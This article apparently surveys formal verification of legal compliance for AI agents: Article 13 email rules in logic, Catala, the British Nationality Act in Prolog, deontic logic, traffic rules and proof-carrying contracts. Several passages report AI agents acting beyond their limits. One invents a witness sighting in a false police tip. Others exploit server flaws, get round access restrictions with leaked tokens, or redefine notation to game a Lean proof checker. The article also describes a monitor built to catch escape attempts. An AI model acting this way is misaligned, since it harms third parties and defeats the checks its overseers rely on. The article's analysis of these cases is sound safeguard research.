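# Formal verification of legal compliance as a way to hold autonomous AI agents accountable

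## What it takes to check that an agent acted lawfully

Formal verification of legal compliance means writing legal duties in a language with exact, mathematical meaning and having a machine check conduct against them. Much of the work applying this to AI agents dates from 2026. An agent here is an AI system that pursues a task by choosing actions and carrying them out through software tools. It acts for a person or organisation, called its principal, and can send messages, move money and edit customer records without anyone checking each step.

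Agents act through tool calls. A tool call is a single request to a program that acts on the world, such as a mail server or a payment service. To send an email, the language model at the core of the agent produces a short structured text that names the tool and gives the recipient, subject line and body. Ordinary software around the model reads that text, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then chooses its next step. Each request can therefore be checked before the tool runs.

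### The Philadelphia tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions its Claude models took on real websites during tests and internal work. Some models exploited basic software flaws to run commands on other people's servers, some worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and others submitted sensitive forms. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) adds that Claude agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a US State Department form, none of which went further.

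One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives a detailed account. Anthropic had set a model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved homicide with a tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page described no one. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

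Anthropic noticed the incident on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police department on 7 or 8 October (accounts differ). The department did not know about it until then, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Officers then found the message in the website's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to investigators. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

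The tip did little damage, but it is a good test case because asking whether the agent did anything wrong involves several questions with different answers.

### Following a rule, obeying the law, answering for it

Anthropic's written instructions barred the model from logging in or opening accounts, buying anything, typing in personal data and making destructive submissions. The company admitted that they "did not rule out form submissions". A program that checked the model's conduct against each item on this list might well have passed it. A false murder tip is arguably destructive, but the program would have needed a definition of "destructive" that covered it. Fortune reports a separate incident in which a Claude model exceeded a limit that the model in Philadelphia had not been given, by submitting forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission.

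Whether an agent complied with a written rule, such as an instruction, a company policy or a contract, depends on what the text says, while whether it acted lawfully depends on the law in force, including court decisions, and on the facts of the case. Many legal systems make it an offence to give the police false information, and such offences usually depend on what the person knew. Anthropic's reading is that Claude was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. Whether that would matter in court, and whose knowledge would count, are legal questions that a list of forbidden clicks cannot settle. An agent can also break a written rule without breaking the law, for example by sending a receipt at nine in the evening when its shop forbids it to send mail after eight.

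Accountability, by contrast, is an identifiable person's duty to explain an action, have it judged and bear the consequences. There was some accountability in the Philadelphia case, where Anthropic explained itself publicly and the police department gave its judgement in a press statement. But this process began only because Anthropic found the tip and disclosed it. The tip was anonymous, and the police had no way to connect it with an AI company. Stan reports that White House officials said afterwards that AI firms must notify affected parties and fix security incidents involving their models, which would make disclosure less dependent on goodwill.

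### A shop's agent and an email

Whether a police tip is lawful is hard for a machine to check because so much depends on state of mind. Marketing email is a far more promising case. Suppose a camping shop gives an agent access to its customer list and email tool, and tells it to promote sleeping bags. One customer bought a tent from the shop last spring. May the agent lawfully email her the offer?

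In the European Union, Article 13 of the ePrivacy Directive sets the general rule that a business may send direct marketing by email only to people who have given prior consent. The rule applies whether a clerk or an agent writes the message. As an exception, a business that obtained a customer's email address in the context of a sale may use it to market its own "similar products or services", provided that the customer had a clear, free and easy chance to refuse when the business collected the address and has that chance again with every message. In either case, the email must not conceal on whose behalf it is sent, and it must include a valid address to which the recipient can send a request to stop.

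*Directive 2002/58/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2002) explains the rule in its recitals, the numbered paragraphs where EU legislators give their reasons. Marketing emails are cheap and easy to send but burden the recipient, so legislators thought it justified to require consent first. They thought it reasonable to allow offers of similar products or services within an existing customer relationship, but only from the company that collected the address. Agents that can write a tailored offer for every name on a list make sending even cheaper.

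With some simplification, the rule fits on one line:

$$\text{MaySend} = \text{Identified} \land \big(\text{Consent} \lor (\text{Customer} \land \text{Similar} \land \text{OptOut} \land \lnot\text{Objected})\big)$$

The symbols $\land$, $\lor$ and $\lnot$ stand for "and", "or" and "not". *Identified* means the email shows whose it is and gives a working address for stop requests. *Consent* means the recipient agreed beforehand. *Customer* means the shop itself obtained her address in the context of a sale, and *Similar* means the offer is for the shop's own similar goods. *OptOut* means she could refuse when the shop obtained her address and can refuse again in this email. *Objected* means she has refused.

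### How a machine can check the email

Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematics to prove that a system or an action meets a precisely stated requirement, called the specification. A tester tries a number of cases and looks for failures, whereas a proof covers every case that the specification describes, including the ones nobody thought to try.

The shop's software can apply the formula with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical statements can all be true together. The software gives the solver the recorded facts, the formula and the statement that *MaySend* is false. If these cannot all be true, the facts guarantee that the email is permitted. Suppose the shop has no consent on record for the tent buyer and nobody has decided whether a sleeping bag is similar to a tent, but every other condition of the customer exception holds. The solver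 will find a consistent case in which *Similar* and *MaySend* are both false, and return it as a counterexample. The software can then hold the email back or refer the matter to a person.

A proof checker confirms each step of a proof it is given, without having to find the proof. Finding the proof may require a huge and unreliable program, such as an AI model, but the checker can be small enough for people to inspect. An agent could therefore submit its own proof that an email is permitted, and the shop would not have to trust the agent's reasoning, because a bad step would fail the check. Lean is a proof checker and programming language in which people can write both rules and proofs.

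Type systems catch errors earlier, before a program runs. Their rules classify the parts of a program and reject unsafe combinations, such as adding a date to a price. The shop's programmers could define "address with recorded consent" as a separate type and write a marketing function that accepts nothing else. If an agent then wrote a program that passed an ordinary address to that function, the type system would reject the program before it could send any email.

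A capability is an unforgeable reference to a resource that also carries the right to use it, so it limits what an agent can attempt. The shop might give its agent a capability to send one customer one message about one order. Without a capability for the marketing list, the agent could not write to that list, however it reasoned about Article 13.

Other methods check a trace, which is the time-ordered record of an agent's messages, tool calls and other events. A runtime monitor is a program that checks the trace as it grows and can block or report an event. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one kind of monitor already in use, a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a testing environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. The classifier estimates whether an action is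 such an attempt, and it can miss some. A formal monitor would compare the trace with an exact rule, such as "no marketing email to an address after an objection from that address".

Formal methods for agents are much less established. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews and a workshop with leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank the ten most important areas for AI security. It puts permission frameworks for agents third and formal verification of security properties ninth. The list describes work still to be done, and several of its authors disclose commercial interests in the recommendations. Its example of a property to verify, that an AI system does not smuggle data out, is much simpler than Article 13.

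### Four questions for any such scheme

Suppose the machine approves the sleeping-bag email, the agent sends it, and the customer complains that it was unlawful. Someone then has to look in four places to find out what went wrong.

Someone has to check that the rule was stated correctly, and the formula above leaves things out. Article 13's consent rule protects natural persons, while the protection of companies depends on national law. The shop's duty to the tent buyer also comes from national law, because a directive instructs member states to legislate. The text itself may be out of date. EUR-Lex displays the 2002 version with a notice that the current consolidated version dates from 19 December 2009, and the directive borrows its definition of consent from a 1995 data protection law that the General Data Protection Regulation has since replaced. A programmer who encoded the wrong text,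 or an AI model that did so by autoformalization (machine translation of ordinary language into a formal language), would produce valid proofs about the wrong rule. The directive also does not define "similar". Lawyers say such a word has open texture, meaning that its application to new cases is not settled in advance. A tent and a sleeping bag are both camping gear, but one is shelter and the other is bedding. Somebody has to decide whether they are similar, because the solver cannot.

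A proof that an email was lawful depends on the facts given to the solver, which takes *Consent* and *Objected* from a database that may be wrong. The customer may have unsubscribed last night through a system that updates the main list once a week. A colleague may have imported a list of strangers with every consent box ticked. Even an accurate tick stands for a legal conclusion, since consent has to be freely given, specific and informed. In all these cases, the proof can be valid even though the email is unlawful. The danger grows if the agent supplies the facts itself. The model in Philadelphia invented a sighting to fill in a form, and an agent could invent consent in the same way.

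A compliance check is reliable only if the agent cannot act without passing it. Security engineers call this complete mediation, meaning that every route to a resource goes through the same control. A check on the shop's email tool controls only that tool. If the agent also has a web browser, it can open a webmail account; if it can run code, it may be able to contact a mail server directly. Bot Mutiny describes a real workaround of this kind from Anthropic's report. A local government ran an online property map whose settings file contained working access tokens. Claude Mythos 5 took the tokens and used them to query the server behind the map directly, so a control in the map's interface would have made no difference. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviours in its report to what it calls persistence: when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around the restriction instead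 of stopping. Blocking an email leaves the agent with such a task, so the check itself creates occasions for going around it. Unless the agent has no other way to send the message, a proof about the email tool is weak evidence about what the agent did. Anthropic's first remedy was to switch off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

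Under *Unsolicited communications*, anyone adversely affected by a breach must be able to bring legal proceedings, including an email provider protecting its business, and the recitals call for penalties on any person who fails to comply. A court can fine the shop but not the agent, because the agent is not a person. However, the error may lie with the agent's supplier, whoever wrote the formula, or whoever kept the consent records. A stored proof could help a court work out who made the error, since it records which rule the machine applied and which facts it took as given, though the shop could also use the proof as an excuse.

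## The case for writing law as rules a computer can run

Article 13 fits on one line because its drafters built it from conditions. Computational law means writing such rules as programs a computer can run, and its advocates hold that much legislation already has this form. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021), which introduces a programming language of that name, gives tax, family benefits, pensions, monetary penalties and private billing contracts as examples, and calls them "algorithms in disguise". Each takes facts about a person and produces an amount or a yes-or-no answer. The paper limits this claim to areas where the law defines its terms well and nobody expects an official to use judgement. Critics doubt that much of the law binding AI agents is like this, since words such as "similar" leave so much open to interpretation.

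Advocates also point out that governments already turn law into code. Any tax office that calculates bills by computer has had to do so, and the tax scholar Sarah Lawsky, in a passage quoted by Mélès in *Logique et linguistique de l'informatisation du droit*, therefore says the question is how to formalise tax law, no longer whether to. Merigoux and colleagues found that in French agencies lawyers write a specification in ordinary prose and programmers work from that, often without going back to the statute. The resulting code is hard to check. *Catala* (2022), an article in the bulletin of France's computing society, prints 17 lines of the official program that calculated tax on 2020 incomes and calls identifying the article of law they implement "mission impossible". Mistakes in such programs can cost people money. Nearly a million Americans received the wrong pandemic relief payment, or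 none, because the tax service had implemented the rules incorrectly.

If programmers and lawyers write each rule next to the legal text, in a language with an exact meaning, a lawyer can check the rule against the text. The same facts always produce the same answer, and anyone who disputes the answer can see which rule produced it.

### The British Nationality Act in 500 rules

The best-known early attempt dates from the summer of 1983. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, describe how Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in two months without legal help. The translation came to roughly 500 rules in Prolog, a language whose programs are lists of logical statements. Each statement has one conclusion and any number of conditions. Under section 1(1) of the Act, a person born in the United Kingdom after the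 Act came into force is a British citizen if, at the time of birth, the father or mother is a citizen or has settled there. In logical notation, with some simplification:

$$\text{Citizen}(x, y) \leftarrow \text{BornInUK}(x, y) \land y \geq \text{Start} \land \text{Parent}(z, x) \land \big(\text{British}(z, y) \lor \text{Settled}(z, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the child, $y$ the date of birth, $z$ a parent and *Start* the date the Act took effect. The arrow means "if".

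Prolog reasons backwards from a conclusion to its conditions. To find out whether a boy called Peter is a citizen, the program looks for a rule that ends in citizenship and checks its conditions one at a time. If a condition depends on another rule, the program goes to that rule, and if no rule can settle the condition, it asks the user, for example, when Peter was born or who his father is. The user can reply "why" to see the rule the program is working on, and can ask "how" at the end to see the chain of rules and facts behind the answer. The program does not interpret vague phrases in the Act, such as "good character", but it can answer that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character.

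Exceptions relied on negation as failure, in which "not Q" counts as true when every attempt to show Q has failed. An exception is therefore treated as not applying unless someone can show that it does. Sergot and colleagues point out that this is safe only where the program has all the relevant information. A shop that reads an empty "objected" field as "has not objected" is likewise assuming that its customer records are complete.

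Formalising the Act exposed a gap in its provision on abandoned newborns. The Act presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom was born there to a qualifying parent, unless someone shows the contrary. The child is therefore a citizen partly because nobody knows who the parents are. If the parents later turn up and neither was a citizen or settled in the country, the child should presumably lose that citizenship, but the Act contains no rule for this. Logicians call such reasoning nonmonotonic, because new information can remove an earlier conclusion. When the team demonstrated the program in January 1984 to Home Office officials who had worked on the Act, someone suggested that such a program could help people draft laws as well as apply them.

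Sergot and colleagues translated the Act by trial and error. Their first version treated parenthood as a permanent fact. But section 47 lets a child become legitimate when its parents marry, so they had to attach a date to parenthood and change every rule that mentioned it. They also concede that although a program can derive consequences from the rules with complete rigour, there is no equally rigorous way to justify the rules themselves. They never intended to build a working system, and COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)* (2022) classes their program as a proof of concept.

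### General rules that give way to exceptions

A programmer usually handles special cases before the general case, but legislators put the general rule first and the exceptions after it, so someone who stops reading too early can get the wrong answer. Section 121 of the US tax code begins by exempting the profit on the sale of a main home if the seller owned it and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. The next subsection caps the exemption at $250,000. The paragraph after that raises the cap to $500,000 for certain married couples, and a later one denies the exemption to anyone who used it on another sale in the previous two years.

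Default logic is a kind of nonmonotonic logic made for this pattern, in which a general rule holds unless an exception displaces it. Catala builds every legal definition out of expressions of the form

$$\langle e_1, \dots, e_n \mid j \Rightarrow c \rangle$$

where $e_1$ to $e_n$ are exceptions, $j$ is the condition of the general rule and $c$ is its conclusion. The computer evaluates the exceptions first. If exactly one of them produces a value, that value is the result. If none does and $j$ is true, the result is $c$. If none does and $j$ is false, the result is empty. If two or more exceptions produce values, the program stops and reports a conflict.

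The general rule sets the tax cap at $250,000, and an exception raises it to $500,000 for qualifying married couples. An exception can have its own exceptions. For example, the Catala tutorial *Going modular with lists* uses an invented tax with a 30% rate for incomes above $100,000 and a 25% rate for the same incomes in overseas territories. The programmer ranks the rules in advance by marking which rule each exception overrides.

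In *Closing the Loop*, Heydari and Leowald (2026) treat a conflict as a sign of ambiguity in the statute and an empty result as a sign of a gap. But Merigoux and colleagues think a conflict shows either a flaw in the law or a mistake by the programmer. The computer cannot determine which, so someone still has to reread the statute.

Much of the benefit comes before the program runs, because writing it forces people to settle details that the statute leaves out. For section 121, a regulation defines a year as 365 days, and the programmer has to specify this because Catala has no built-in year. The two years of ownership and the two years of residence need not overlap, so the code has to record them separately. Merigoux and colleagues needed four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers to encode about 15% of the section. This slow pace is one reason why Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law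 and Order*, use language models to translate tax forms into Lean.

Merigoux and colleagues also used the proof checker F\* to prove that the central step in translating Catala into a simpler programming language preserves its meaning. The proof is about 3,500 lines long and does not cover every feature of the language. The working compiler contains a separate version of the step, about 100 lines long, which the team compared with the proved version by eye.

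### French family benefits

For a larger trial, Merigoux and colleagues encoded the whole calculation of French family benefits, which is set out in 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. The program is about 1,500 lines long, including the text of the law. It gave the same results as the official online simulator on their test cases. But the simulator left out children in the care of social services, so the team also read its source code, which belongs to the open-source project OpenFisca. They found that the code omitted the rule in article L755-12 that the income cap on the benefits does not apply to families with a single child in overseas territories. The code was corrected after they reported the error.

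The tests had missed the error because nobody had thought to try such a family. *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2025) automates the search for cases. It runs a Catala program on one set of facts, records each condition that determined which branch the program took, and uses a solver to find new facts that would lead to a different branch. It generated hundreds of thousands of test cases, covering every branch of the programs it was tried on, including one for French housing benefits. Someone who knows the law must still determine the right answer in each case.

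Merigoux and colleagues tested whether people with legal training can check code against the law by reading it. They gave 18 French law students, none of whom had programmed before, a short introduction to section 121 and its Catala version, in which the researchers had reversed one comparison sign. After a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required. Two of the seven had spotted the error. The team found this very encouraging after a two-hour course, and the students were reading foreign tax law. Still, the other five were ready to certify a program that was wrong, and the case for computational law depends heavily on lawyers catching such mistakes.

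French officials run tax law as code, though mostly in older languages. According to *Étude formelle de l'implémentation du code des impôts*, the tax authority calculates income tax with a program written in its own language, called M. Merigoux and colleagues put the system at 80,000 lines of M and 6,000 lines of hand-written C, and say that only a handful of experts can audit it. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2021) reports that the authority was officially moving its production system to Mlang, a modern tool for processing M code.

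Catala itself is at an earlier stage. Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026) lists two proofs of concept, carried out with the tax authority and the national family benefits fund, but mentions no system that uses Catala to collect tax or pay benefits. Inria, the French research institute behind the language, still describes it on the software's download page, *package catala*, as a research project with an unstable compiler.

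### The email rule as a default with exceptions

Article 13 has the same shape as section 121. The ban on sending is the general rule, consent is one exception, *A*, and the existing-customer rule is another, *B*, which in turn gives way to an objection. Leaving aside the requirement that the email identify its sender, a first attempt looks like this:

$$A = \langle\ \mid \text{Consent} \Rightarrow \text{yes} \rangle$$

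$$B = \langle\, \langle\ \mid \text{Objected} \Rightarrow \text{no} \rangle \mid \text{Customer} \land \text{Similar} \land \text{OptOut} \Rightarrow \text{yes} \rangle$$

$$\text{MaySend} = \langle A, B \mid \text{true} \Rightarrow \text{no} \rangle$$

Suppose the shop's lawyer has decided that sleeping bags count as similar to tents. The woman who bought a tent last spring has not consented, so *A* is empty. She has not objected either, so the inner exception in *B* is empty and *B* gives "yes". Exactly one exception has produced a value, so the agent may send the email. A second customer also bought a tent but unsubscribed in May. For him, *A* is empty and *B* gives "no", so the agent may not email him.

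The program treated the lawyer's decision about sleeping bags as a fact. Other programming languages can leave such a question open. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes one, s(LAW), which generates several answers depending on how someone resolves an ambiguity. For the first customer, it could return "yes" if the goods are similar and "no" if they are not.

Suppose a third customer bought a tent and also joined the shop's mailing list. Both *A* and *B* give "yes", which Catala treats as a conflict, so the program stops. The law is clear here, since either ground is enough. The programmer made the mistake of writing the two grounds as competing rules instead of joining them with "or".

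A fourth person has never bought anything. He joined the mailing list in January and unsubscribed in March. *A* gives "yes", *B* gives "no", and the program stops again. This time the conflict points to a real omission. The one-line formula for Article 13 would have let the email through for as long as the consent box stayed ticked, although EU data protection law allows people to withdraw consent at any time and to object to direct marketing. The objection has to override both grounds:

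$$\text{MaySend} = \langle\, \langle\, \langle\ \mid \text{Objected} \Rightarrow \text{no} \rangle \mid \text{Consent} \lor (\text{Customer} \land \text{Similar} \land \text{OptOut}) \Rightarrow \text{yes} \rangle \mid \text{true} \Rightarrow \text{no} \rangle$$

This gives the right answer for all four people. It would not work for a fifth, who unsubscribes in March and signs up again in May. She has both an objection and a consent on record, and the right answer depends on which came later.

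### Order, deadlines and duties after a breach

Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The symbol $\Box$ means "at every moment from now on", and $\Diamond_{\leq t}$ means "at some moment within the next $t$". Another operator, $\mathcal{W}$, joins two statements: $p\ \mathcal{W}\ q$ means that $p$ holds until $q$ happens, or for ever if $q$ never happens. The rule for people who unsubscribe becomes

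$$\Box\big(\text{Objects} \rightarrow (\lnot \text{Marketing}\ \mathcal{W}\ \text{Consents})\big)$$

After any objection, the shop sends no marketing until the person gives fresh consent. A runtime monitor can check this against an agent's trace.

Deadlines work in a similar way. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that learns of a personal data breach must normally notify the authorities within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Without the exception, the rule is $\Box(\text{Aware} \rightarrow \Diamond_{\leq 72\text{h}}\, \text{Notify})$. Months are harder to count than hours, because one month after 31 January might be the last day of February or the first of March. The language Heydari and Leowald propose, an extension of Catala, therefore includes explicit rules for rounding dates.

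Their proposal also adds operators for obligation, permission and prohibition from deontic logic, the logic of what people ought to do and may do. If $O(p)$ means that $p$ is obligatory, then $p$ is forbidden when $O(\lnot p)$ holds and permitted otherwise. The operators are useful because people break rules. "The shop must honour objections" can be true on a day when the shop ignores one, and a program that could only record what happened could not express the duty the shop failed to meet.

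Breaches also cause the best-known difficulty in the field. Imagine that a shop has three rules for people who have unsubscribed:

- It must not send them marketing.
- If it sends them no marketing, it must not send them an apology either.
- If it does send them marketing, it must apologise.

One night the shop's agent emails the sleeping-bag offer to someone on the unsubscribed list. In standard deontic logic, something is obligatory if it happens in every ideal world, meaning every world where all duties are met. In all those worlds the shop sends no marketing and so, by the second rule, does not apologise. The logic therefore implies that the shop must not apologise, but by the third rule it must, because the email has been sent. Each of the three rules is sensible, yet a single breach leaves the shop with contradictory duties. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle of this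 form in 1963, and logicians call a duty like the one in the third rule a contrary-to-duty obligation.

A common fix is to make obligations depend on circumstances. $O(p \mid q)$ means that $p$ holds in the best of the worlds where $q$ is true. Among the worlds where the shop has already sent the marketing email, the best are those where it apologises, so it must apologise. This obligation no longer depends on what the shop should have done in a world without the email.

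Heydari and Leowald let one derived duty trigger another. Suppose an objection creates a duty to send no marketing, and the objection and that duty together create a duty to send nothing else. The program derives both duties. Unrestricted chaining of this kind brings back Chisholm's problem, because it treats the first duty as met even after somebody has broken it. Any program meant to hold agents accountable has to handle broken duties, since much of the relevant law concerns what people must do once something has gone wrong. Under the data breach rule, for example, an organisation that misses the 72-hour deadline must give its reasons for the delay.

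### Traffic law for automated vehicles

Engineers working on automated vehicles were studying how to check a machine's conduct against the law well before today's AI agents existed. In *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), Albert Rizaldi and Matthias Althoff proposed that a vehicle shown to have obeyed the traffic rules should not be held responsible for a collision, and that showing this requires rules precise enough to check. They wrote part of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic in formal logic and used Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean.

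Safe distance is a good example of how this works. German traffic law requires drivers, as a general rule, to leave enough room to stop behind the vehicle in front even if it brakes suddenly. The regulation gives no number of metres, but physics can supply one. Call the speed of the car behind $v_b$ and that of the car in front $v_f$, and let $a_b$ and $a_f$ be how hard each can brake. The car behind carries on at full speed for a reaction time $t$ before it starts to brake. It needs a distance of $v_b t + v_b^2/2a_b$ to stop, while the car in front needs $v_f^2/2a_f$. The gap between them must make up the difference:

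$$d_{\text{safe}} = v_b t + \frac{v_b^2}{2a_b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_f}$$

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), both can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and the automated car behind reacts in half a second. The last two terms cancel, and the safe distance is 15 metres. If the car behind can brake at only 6 metres per second squared, perhaps because it is heavily loaded, the safe distance rises to about 34 metres. A gap of 25 metres is therefore lawful only under the first assumption, and whoever writes the checker has to choose which braking rate to assume.

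The formula compares only the places where the two cars stop, which is not enough to rule out a collision. If the car behind is much faster but can brake much harder, it may hit the car in front while both are still moving, even though its stopping point is further back. Rizaldi, Fabian Immler and Althoff worked through the possible cases in 2016 and used Isabelle to prove a safe-distance checker correct.

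A distance formula is still not a complete traffic rule. If another car cuts in closely ahead, the driver behind is suddenly too close through no fault of their own. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Sebastian Maierhofer and colleagues deal with this by allowing the vehicle behind some time to restore the gap. In simplified form:

$$\Box\big((\text{Ahead} \land \lnot \text{RecentCutIn}) \rightarrow \text{gap} \geq d_{\text{safe}}\big)$$

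*Ahead* means that another vehicle is in front in the same lane, and *RecentCutIn* means that it moved there within a set number of seconds. The team used court decisions as well as traffic regulations to make the rules precise, and tested them on recordings of real motorway traffic. Such a checker mostly needs position, speed and time, which sensors can measure, although with some error.

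## The case for demanding a proof before every action

A safe-distance checker can calculate whether a car is too close without the agent's help, because researchers worked out the formula in advance. Many rules have no such formula. One action can have dozens of possible outcomes, and showing that none breaks a rule may take a long search. Some researchers would have the agent do this search and let it act only after a proof checker accepts its proof that the action complies.

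### Proof-carrying code

This division of labour comes from research on operating systems. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) looked for a way to let a kernel, the core program that controls a computer, run code from strangers. Their kernel publishes a safety policy, and each program comes with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes the method in detail.

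The host, the system that will run the program, writes a policy with two parts. The safety rules list what a program may do and under what conditions. For example, a program may read a memory address only if it holds the right kind of data. The interface states what the host guarantees when it starts the program and what the program must guarantee when it finishes. A simple procedure computes one logical statement, called the verification condition, from the program and the policy. If someone can prove this statement, the program obeys the policy. The program's author finds the proof and attaches it to the program. The host computes the statement again and checks the proof against it, so that nobody can substitute a proof of a different statement. If the proof is valid, the host can run the program any number of times without further checks.

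Necula's main example is a program, written in hand-optimised machine code, that adds up the numbers in a list. A single wrong address could make it read memory it isn't allowed to access. The programmer has to supply a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop, namely that one processor register still points to a valid list and another holds a whole number. With that statement, a short proof covers lists of any length. However, the policy's only condition on the result is that it must be a whole number. A program that always returned zero would also pass, so the proof assures the host that the program is safe as the policy defines it, but not that it adds correctly.

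The host does not have to know or trust the program's author. A digital signature can show who wrote a program, but as Necula points out, trusted people make mistakes and sometimes act maliciously. If someone tampers with the program or the proof in transit, the check normally fails. If it still succeeds, the altered program also obeys the policy.

Necula and Lee (1998), in *Safe, Untrusted Agents Using Proof-Carrying Code*, applied the method to mobile agents, programs that travelled from one computer to run on another. Those agents were ordinary code, so a host could analyse them instruction by instruction before running them. Nobody can yet do this for a language model, so the proposals for today's agents attach proofs to the agent's actions rather than to the model.

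### The argument for provably compliant systems

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) wanted to extend proof-carrying code to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of thinking at least as well as people. They use the term "provably compliant system" for any hardware, software or social system that provably meets a formal specification. They argue that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem, so people could rely on a checked proof even from an AI that was trying to deceive them. Training an AI to behave well offers no comparable assurance, because it is hard to tell whether the training has worked.

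Tegmark and Omohundro propose "provable contracts", in which secure hardware checks that an action meets a specification before it happens. Without a proof of safety, a drone would not take off and a DNA synthesiser would not run. A "meta-contract" would constrain other contracts, for instance by requiring them all to obey local laws. They say such systems would comply "not by fear of sanctions from a court" but because breaking the contract would be physically impossible.

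In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro argues that legal liability works only if victims can find out who caused the harm, and he expects AGI systems to be good at hiding where they came from. He also thinks that human approval of each action would fail, since people are slow and an AGI could manipulate, bribe or blackmail them. He proposes that people instead write the constraints and let machines enforce them. Smart contracts, which are programs that carry out transactions on a blockchain, already do something similar, but programmers have to specify a response to every situation. In a provable contract they specify only the constraints, and each participant chooses its own actions and proves that they comply. The trusted part, a proof checker, can be very small. One for the formal language Metamath is 708 lines long.

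The point about proof is correct, but it does not support the paper's subtitle, which calls this the only path to controllable AGI. A system that provably meets its specification can still do harm that the specification does not rule out, just as Necula's program could return the wrong sum. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to write the specifications, with help from AI. They suggest starting with well-defined requirements, such as keeping anyone without valid credentials out of a computer, before attempting "don't drive humanity extinct". Most legal duties fall between those two in difficulty. Omohundro accepts that provable contracts would have to be integrated with the legal system, but leaves most of that work to others.

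In 2023 the plan also depended on AI that was much better at finding proofs than the systems of the day. This is now less of an obstacle. The most detailed design for today's agents, from October 2026, assumes that language models can already find formal proofs at scale.

### A contract for a family holiday

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes that design. A contract can bind a principal's own agent or an agent hired from another company. In the paper's running example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book hotels for three nights and obtain a visa. The family cannot inspect the agent, and the agency earns commission from some hotels.

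The contract has clauses, which must hold at every moment while it is running. The agent may commit the family to spending at most €2,000, including fees. It may send the passport only to the consulate. It may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. In symbols:

$$B(x) \iff x.\text{spent} \leq 2000 \ \land\ x.\text{discl} \subseteq \text{Approved} \ \land\ \forall (h,n,m) \in x.\text{booked}.\ \ x.\text{rating}(h) \geq 7$$

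Here $x$ is the record of the task so far. The first part caps the money committed, including sums that hotels have yet to charge. In the second, *discl* is the set of recipients who have been sent the passport, and $\subseteq$ means that all of them must be in the set *Approved*, which contains only the consulate. In the third, $\forall$ means "for every", so every hotel $h$ booked on a night $n$ for an amount $m$ must have a rating of at least 7.

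No formula can determine whether a hotel is good enough, so the parties appoint an "expert", in this case an AI model with a fixed prompt that rates hotels from photos and reviews. They agree in advance that its recorded answer counts as true for this contract.

The contract also sets a goal of booking each of the three nights and obtaining the visa. If the agent achieves the goal, the agency receives €300. If the authorities refuse the visa, or 30 days pass, the family gets the €300 back.

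The agent runs inside a program called the Airlock, which holds the passport and the €300. The agent can act on the outside world only through five tools, which rate a hotel, book a room, download mail, send the passport and claim payment. Anyone can host the Airlock, because both parties can verify which software it is running before they sign.

### What the agent has to prove

Each tool comes with a model of its effects, written $D(i, s, s')$, which means that a call with input $i$, starting from state $s$, may lead to state $s'$ during the call or at its end. For a €900 booking, the model allows the committed total to stay the same or rise by up to €900. The model must also allow for changes the agent does not cause, such as new mail or a cancellation by the hotel. It may include states that never occur, as long as it includes every state that can.

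The agent does not see everything. It can read the task records and any messages it has retrieved, but not the contents of the passport. Its proof must therefore work for every state that fits what it can see. Ciliberto and colleagues call the statement it has to prove the obligation. Leaving aside delays, the obligation for a call with input $i$ and a view $v$ is:

$$\forall s\ \Big[\big(\text{View}(s) = v \land C(s)\big) \rightarrow \big(\exists s'\, D(i,s,s') \ \land\ \forall s'\,(D(i,s,s') \rightarrow C(s'))\big)\Big]$$

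$C$ stands for the contract's clauses, $s$ ranges over states in which the contract is running, and $\exists$ means "there is". In every state that fits the agent's view and meets the clauses, the model must allow at least one outcome, and every outcome it allows must also meet the clauses. Without the requirement of at least one outcome, the agent could get a call approved without showing anything about its effects, because "every outcome meets the clauses" is trivially true if the model does not cover that call.

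The Airlock itself writes the obligation and accepts only a proof of that exact statement. The meaning of a line of Lean depends on the definitions around it, so an agent that could redefine the notation might turn a demanding obligation into a trivial one and then prove it correctly. Ciliberto and colleagues note that AI agents have already exploited a Lean submission system in this way.

Suppose the agent has booked nothing yet. It asks the expert to rate Hotel Aurora and receives a rating of 8. The agent then requests one night at the hotel for €900. Its proof has to show that the total will not exceed €2,000, that the passport will not be sent to anyone new, and that Aurora's rating is at least 7. All three are true in every outcome possible under the model, so the agent can prove the obligation. The Airlock checks the proof and books the room.

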